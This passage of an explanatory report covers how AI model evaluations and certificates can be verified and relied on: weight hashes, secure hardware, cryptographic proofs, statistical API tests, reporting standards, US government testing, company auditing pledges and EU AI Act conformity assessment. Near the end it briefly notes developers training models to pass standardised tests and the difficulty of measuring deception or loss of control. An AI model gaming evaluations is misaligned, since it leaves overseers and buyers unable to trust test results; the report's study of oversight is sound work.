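A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different fingerprint, and with a good hashing method, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The evaluator puts the fingerprint of the tested weights in its report, and an inspector later compares it with the fingerprint of the weights in use.

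Hashing the weights takes little compute, but the inspector needs access to the developer's servers. A mismatch may be harmless if, for example, the developer has stored the same weights in a different format. A match shows only that the weights are the same. In August and September 2025, several faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer conversations, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. None of these faults changed the weights, so a hash would have matched throughout.

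**Secure hardware.** Some chips can produce signed evidence of what they are running. The chip calculates a hash of the model and software loaded into its protected memory, then signs it with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the evaluator's report. If the hash also covered the serving software and system prompt, the comparison would reveal changes to those too.

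Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Its security is less certain. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could extract signing keys from up-to-date servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the developer or its cloud provider has that access.

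**Cryptographic proofs.** A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment that ties it to a specific set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that those weights produced a given answer. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip or see the weights.

These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than many leading models. Proving every answer would be impractical, but an inspector could demand proofs for a random sample. If 1% of answers came from a different model, demanding 300 proofs would give the inspector a 95% chance of catching at least one of those answers. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours of computing. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before learning which the inspector had chosen.

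**Statistical tests of an interface.** Outsiders who can only send prompts can check whether a provider is serving the tested model by comparing the answers with a trusted sample from that model. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. Collecting about 385 answers for each sample gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the provider sends only half its traffic to the substitute, the difference falls to 5 percentage points, and testers need about 1,500 answers per sample for the same chance of detecting it. They can manage with fewer if they use many prompts and compare the full text of the answers.

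Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in 2024 to test 31 commercial interfaces offering Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Such a result does not show why the answers differ or whether they are worse. A provider could also recognise an evaluator's account and give it the right model, so testers should use ordinary customer accounts.

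A reasonable minimum for a closed model would be a detailed version record, a hash that the evaluator calculates itself, and regular statistical tests through ordinary accounts. These measures would expose accidental changes and careless substitutions, but not reliably a determined developer that controls the hardware, which is one reason the highest assurance levels still cannot be achieved.

### What a report has to disclose

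Readers can check an evaluation only if they know how the evaluator carried it out. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and non-profit groups. It asks for six kinds of information:

- **Relevance.** Which ability the test measures, how it relates to a threat and what score would cause concern.
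- **Construction and scoring.** How many questions there are, who wrote the answers and how people or AI models graded the responses, with a sample question.
- **Elicitation.** The exact versions tested, whether safeguards were on, and which prompts, tools and computing resources the testers used.
- **Performance.** The score, its uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Comparison.** How people did on the same test, who they were, and how much time and help they had.
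- **Interpretation.** What the developer concluded and what evidence would have changed its mind.

The last item would answer questions like Mowshowitz's about which score would have shown that Mythos 5.2 crossed CB-2. The item on versions would help prevent confusion such as that over the biology scores for Mythos 5.1.

STREAM makes a test easier to assess, but it does not ensure that the test is valid or the report honest. An outside evaluator should also disclose who paid, what access it had, what the company removed and whether the company could have stopped publication.

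### Government testing under Executive Order 14409

A government can test models without relying on a developer's fees. The US Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to publish the results.

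On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to require a licence.

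The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which would make the results more likely to apply to what customers receive.

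It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, but harder to justify keeping secret the rules on which models the framework covers, who sees them and what happens afterwards. The order's benchmark also covers only cyberattacks, so a good result would not show that a model is safe in other ways.

Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that companies now need the president's permission in practice, without public rules or a clear way to challenge a refusal. He worries that an administration could favour its allies.

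Supporters can point out that the order explicitly rejects licensing. Conner himself accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes a law that permits temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends giving the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that already evaluates models. The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks, but an intelligence agency has less reason to publish its methods, which outsiders need to judge a result.

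### What companies promised in autumn 2026

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work, direct contact with the board, and protection from retaliation. They would let companies redact only for specified reasons, such as security or privacy, and only for a limited time. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, and pay that does not depend on what they find.

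Anthropic's choices illustrate how much the definition of independence matters. On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic financially, but the two have had a joint business group since December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. This appears to conflict with the letter's rule against other significant business.

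METR's arrangement comes closer to the letter's conditions. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

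On 29 September, six companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord set no deadlines, but the White House added some in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

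The commitments could bring outside auditors into companies that have had little such scrutiny, but they leave large gaps. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Companies can hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so the auditors may at first have little to check against. The companies also hire their own auditors, as the plants did in Gujarat.

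### Proposals for a different system

With a central fund, developers could pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. They would contribute according to their size, and an independent body would assign evaluators and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The body's options would be limited, because few groups can evaluate a frontier model and a biologist cannot replace a cybersecurity specialist. It could assign evaluators at random within each specialism, but if only one group were qualified, random assignment would make no difference and the repeat tests would matter more.

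Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. That body inspects auditors' work, much as Gujarat's re-checks did, and can punish them. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, whereas Gujarat assigned them at random.

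*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund that authority through fees but do not choose their examiners. AI companies could fund a testing body in the same way, without choosing their examiners, provided they did not control its budget or board.

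Several bills in Congress would replace promises with legal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a government testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations before release for systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. OpenAI backs another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Conner describes it and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems with the current system. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

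## How certification works and when a certificate can be relied on

Few buyers have the time or skill to read an evaluator's report, so many look for a certificate instead. A certificate reduces a long examination to a single statement that something meets a standard. How far buyers can rely on it depends on what the certifier examined, against which requirements, and how recently.

### From a standard to a certificate

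Certification follows much the same steps in most industries. Suppose a company that makes medical chatbots wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023.

1. A standards body writes the requirements. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must set a policy on AI, assess the risks and the effects of its systems on people, assign responsibilities, and check and improve its own processes.
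2. The company and the certifier agree on a scope. The company might include the team that builds its chatbot and leave out the team that trains the underlying model.
3. Auditors assess the company. They read its documents first, then interview staff and inspect a sample of records.
4. Someone at the certifying body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which usually lasts three years.
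5. Auditors return at least once a year for surveillance, when they check part of the system. They reassess all of it before the certificate expires.
6. If the company does not correct a serious failure, the certifier suspends the certificate, narrows its scope or withdraws it.
7. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifier's competence and watches some of its audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers need in order to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

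An accreditation body reviews only a sample of a certifier's audits, just as the certifier reviews only a sample of a company's records. It can therefore find the certifier competent without knowing whether a particular audit was any good. Buyers should also look up the certificate in the certifier's register, because a company may leave a suspended certificate on its website.

### Organisations, products and people

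| What the certificate covers | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has processes for managing AI and follows them, within the scope | Whether any particular product is accurate or safe |
| A product | A European certificate for a medical device | The product met stated requirements for a stated purpose | Later changes and other uses |
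| A person | The AI Governance Professional certificate, from the privacy association IAPP | The person passed an exam | Whether they do a particular job well |

Companies often advertise the first kind as if it were the second. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited certifier had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The gap in its bioweapon filters on contractors' platforms opened four months later, so a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the filters were working would have been wrong. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake, because the platforms may have been outside the certificate's scope, and auditors who sample a company's processes can easily miss one unprotected route to a model.

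### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had European approval for its breast implants while it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law let makers of such devices choose a procedure in which a notified body examined their quality system and the design file. A notified body is an organisation that a government designates to carry out legally required assessments. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

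TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived and showed them paperwork for the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had them. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

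The auditors checked whether PIP had procedures for making the implant described in its file, but patients needed to know what was inside the implants surgeons were using. Laboratory tests of a few implants bought from hospitals could have shown this. Purchase records might also have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's medical device rules now require notified bodies to carry out a surprise audit at least once every five years.

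Most companies, unlike PIP, do not lie to their auditors. A good quality system makes honest mistakes less likely, so its approval is some evidence in a product's favour. But an auditor of an AI company could similarly approve its testing procedures without testing the product. The auditor could instead test the product through an ordinary customer account, much as an auditor of an implant maker could test implants bought from a hospital.

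### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as AI for robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts CVs and the scoring of exams.

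These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as sorting CVs | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification | The maker or a notified body if the maker has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
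| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 43 conformity assessment*, a public authority acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists three checks for a maker that assesses its own system. The maker must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to look at the system before it goes on sale. The CE mark on such a system, for example CV-sorting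 software, represents only the maker's own declaration, though an employer who sees it may think an independent body has approved the software.

Adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory. If product law lets a manufacturer skip that assessment by following recognised standards, it can now do so only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is a listed use and may also be a regulated product, namely a medical device. If it is, the maker follows the medical device procedure, which usually involves a notified body.

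A notified body can access the training and testing data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the maker's are unsatisfactory. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. The 2026 regulation extends the checks on quality systems, including these audits, to AI in regulated products. These powers give notified bodies the means to avoid a repeat of PIP, but much depends on how often they choose to use them.

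A notified body may be competent to assess one kind of system but not another. The 2026 regulation introduces codes that specify which products and AI technologies each body may assess. Bodies already designated under certain product laws can start assessing AI in products covered by those laws without first getting a separate designation, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028.

### What presumption of conformity means

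A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, makers who follow it gain a "presumption of conformity". As the Commission explained to the EU's Ombudsman, this means they are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. It is a legal status rather than a finding about the product, so a system that follows a weak standard can be presumed compliant and still do harm.

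The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

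EN 18286 covers a company's processes, and evidence of that kind failed to protect PIP's patients. There are no harmonised standards yet for the requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy, robustness and data quality. If the duties applied today, makers of biometric systems would therefore need a notified body to assess their systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the standard is not part of the harmonised set. adamleonsmith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. A company may still find its ISO work useful when preparing for the Act.

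### Changes and monitoring after sale

A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. According to The Art of Service's summary of the rule, changes that occur as a system continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the maker defined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system can update itself every month without a new assessment if it stays within limits that the maker set and assessed, but using the same system to screen job applicants would require one.

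Makers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as people use them. The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for makers' monitoring plans. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A voluntary template lets makers fit their plans to their own products, but buyers will find the plans harder to compare.

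Older systems are largely exempt. If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the duties start, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore legally buy a high-risk system in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act, so it should ask whether and when the system was assessed.

### Who writes the standards

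The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, for AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people in the process opposed this departure from the usual search for consensus.

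Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of standards that have legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release meeting minutes. The group had already asked for the affiliations, and the Commission had replied that it held no documents showing them.

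The Commission defended its oversight. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, and about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it does not write the technical content.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). That request seems right, because although citing a standard settles its legal effect, outsiders need to know who argued for a requirement to judge whether it is weak for technical or commercial reasons.

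### How far a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Suppose 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones would pass a certifier's assessment. The effect of a certificate is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that a system is sound divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after = odds before × (share of sound systems that pass/share of unsound systems that pass)

If a certifier passes 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones, a certificate doubles the odds that a system is sound (0.80/0.40 = 2). For a buyer who thought the chance was 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a chance of 67%. A buyer's estimate should rise from 10% to only 18%, or from 90% to 95%. If the certifier became more lenient and passed 95% of sound systems and 90% of unsound ones, a certificate would raise an estimate of 50% to only 51%.

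A refusal would be stronger evidence than a certificate. Sound systems fail 20% of the time and unsound ones 60%, so a refusal divides the odds that the system is sound by three and lowers the buyer's confidence from 50% to 25%. But certifiers usually publish lists of the companies they have certified, not of those they have refused.

Repeated attempts make a certificate less informative. Suppose each certifier passes 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones, and a maker can try up to three certifiers with independent results. A sound system then has a 99% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.2³), and an unsound one has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). A certificate would raise a buyer's confidence that the system is sound from 50% to only 56%. To guard against this, the AI Act requires makers to declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body, though they can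 choose which one to use. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certain refusals.

Buyers can't do this calculation precisely, because the two pass rates for AI certificates appear to be unknown. Certifiers or regulators could estimate them by thoroughly testing random samples of systems that passed and systems that failed. Buyers can still ask a certifier what share of applicants it refuses and how often it suspends certificates. The certifier should be able to explain a very low refusal rate, which may reflect leniency or good companies that prepared well.

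### Who chooses to apply

When certification is voluntary, the usefulness of a certificate also depends on which companies apply. Suppose the assessment passes 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones. If 30% of makers of sound systems apply and 60% of makers of unsound ones do, perhaps because they have more need to reassure buyers, then 24% of all sound systems (0.30 × 0.80) and 24% of all unsound ones (0.60 × 0.40) get certificates. The certificate is then useless to a buyer, because certified systems are no more likely to be sound than others, even though the assessment is as good as before. Economists call this adverse selection.

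Benjamin Edelman, an American economist, found a worse case among websites. TRUSTe certified sites' privacy practices but relied heavily on what their operators reported. Edelman checked sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. In his study of adverse selection in online trust certifications, published in 2011 with data from 2006, he found that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. On these figures, the odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 without the certificate and 17.5 to 1 with it, so the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious.

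The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it probably wasn't just that certified sites were larger and more complicated, with more ways to go wrong. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's ratings covered more than the privacy practices TRUSTe certified. Some sites may have kept their privacy promises and still distributed unwanted software. But few visitors would have made that distinction, and the seal encouraged general trust.

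Sites certified by the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Voluntary certification can therefore work if bad candidates expect to fail and so don't apply. Their absence makes the certificate better evidence than the pass rates suggest.

When certification is compulsory, companies must apply for it. This matters most when the people at risk cannot choose the product. A job applicant cannot stop an employer from using uncertified CV-sorting software, and the employer may care more about the software's price than about unfair rejections. But making certification compulsory does not make the assessment more accurate. It can also keep small companies out of the market, delay useful products if notified bodies are scarce, and spread a mistake in the standard to every product.

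The case for compulsory outside certification is strongest when a system could seriously harm people who have no say in its use, and a test can separate sound systems from unsound ones. For CV-sorting software, the EU has made the requirements compulsory without requiring an outside check. This is cheaper, but it relies heavily on the authorities that inspect products after sale.

### Planning for updates in advance

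A product certificate applies to the version that the certifier assessed, but AI makers may want to update their products every few weeks. Reassessing the product after every update would be slow and might discourage makers from fixing known faults. Without reassessment, the certificate could soon describe a version that has been replaced. A management-system certificate remains valid through these updates, but only because it does not cover any particular version.

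The FDA, the American medical regulator, has a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Its guidance for AI describes three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and the way users will receive the update
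- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system plans to add a second type of camera. In the plan, the maker names the camera and commits to testing the updated system on photographs of 200 new patients with the disease. The lower end of the 95% interval for the detection rate must be above 85%, which, using the Wilson interval, requires detecting at least 180 of the 200 cases. The plan would also need a similar test on healthy patients. The maker can release the update without a new application if it passes, but not if it fails. Adding a second disease, such as glaucoma, would change the system's purpose and require a new application.

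If the maker compares each update only with the previous version and accepts a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could lose ten points in total, so the plan needs a fixed minimum. It should also limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark with each one, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A version that detects exactly 85% of cases has about a 2.5% chance of passing this test, but if the maker tries ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%.

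These plans suit changes that a maker can describe and measure beforehand. A company whose chatbot runs on another developer's model usually cannot predict what the next model will do differently. It could promise to repeat its old tests, but a new model may fail in ways those tests don't cover. Replacing the model is more like launching a new product than adding a camera, and the certifier should treat it that way.

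### Whether general-purpose models are ready for standards

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

There is a good case for waiting. A standard works best when experts already agree on how to measure a property, and they do not agree on how to measure deception or loss of control. Standards also take a long time to produce. EN 18286 was cited 41 months after the Commission's first request, while Anthropic released three generations of its leading models between June and November 2026. A committee that set tests and pass marks today might find that models had outgrown them before it published them, as happened to Anthropic's own tests of research skill. Developers would also have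 a reason to train their models to pass the tests, and those that did would gain a legal presumption that the evidence did not justify.

Waiting to set common requirements also has drawbacks, because each developer sets its own thresholds in the meantime and outsiders struggle to compare them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories say that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

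The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes the European committee's AI standards as focused on procedures and documentation. It suggests that a benchmarking institute address the substantive questions that the standards avoid or answer inadequately. Such an institute could revise its tests faster than a standards committee, but it would need protection from the developers whose models it tested.

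The objections to early standards apply mainly to pass marks for safety. Experts can standardise how developers identify the version they tested, report uncertainty, record incidents and give evaluators access before agreeing on how to measure deception. A certificate based on these standards should state only that the developer followed the procedure, not that the model is safe.
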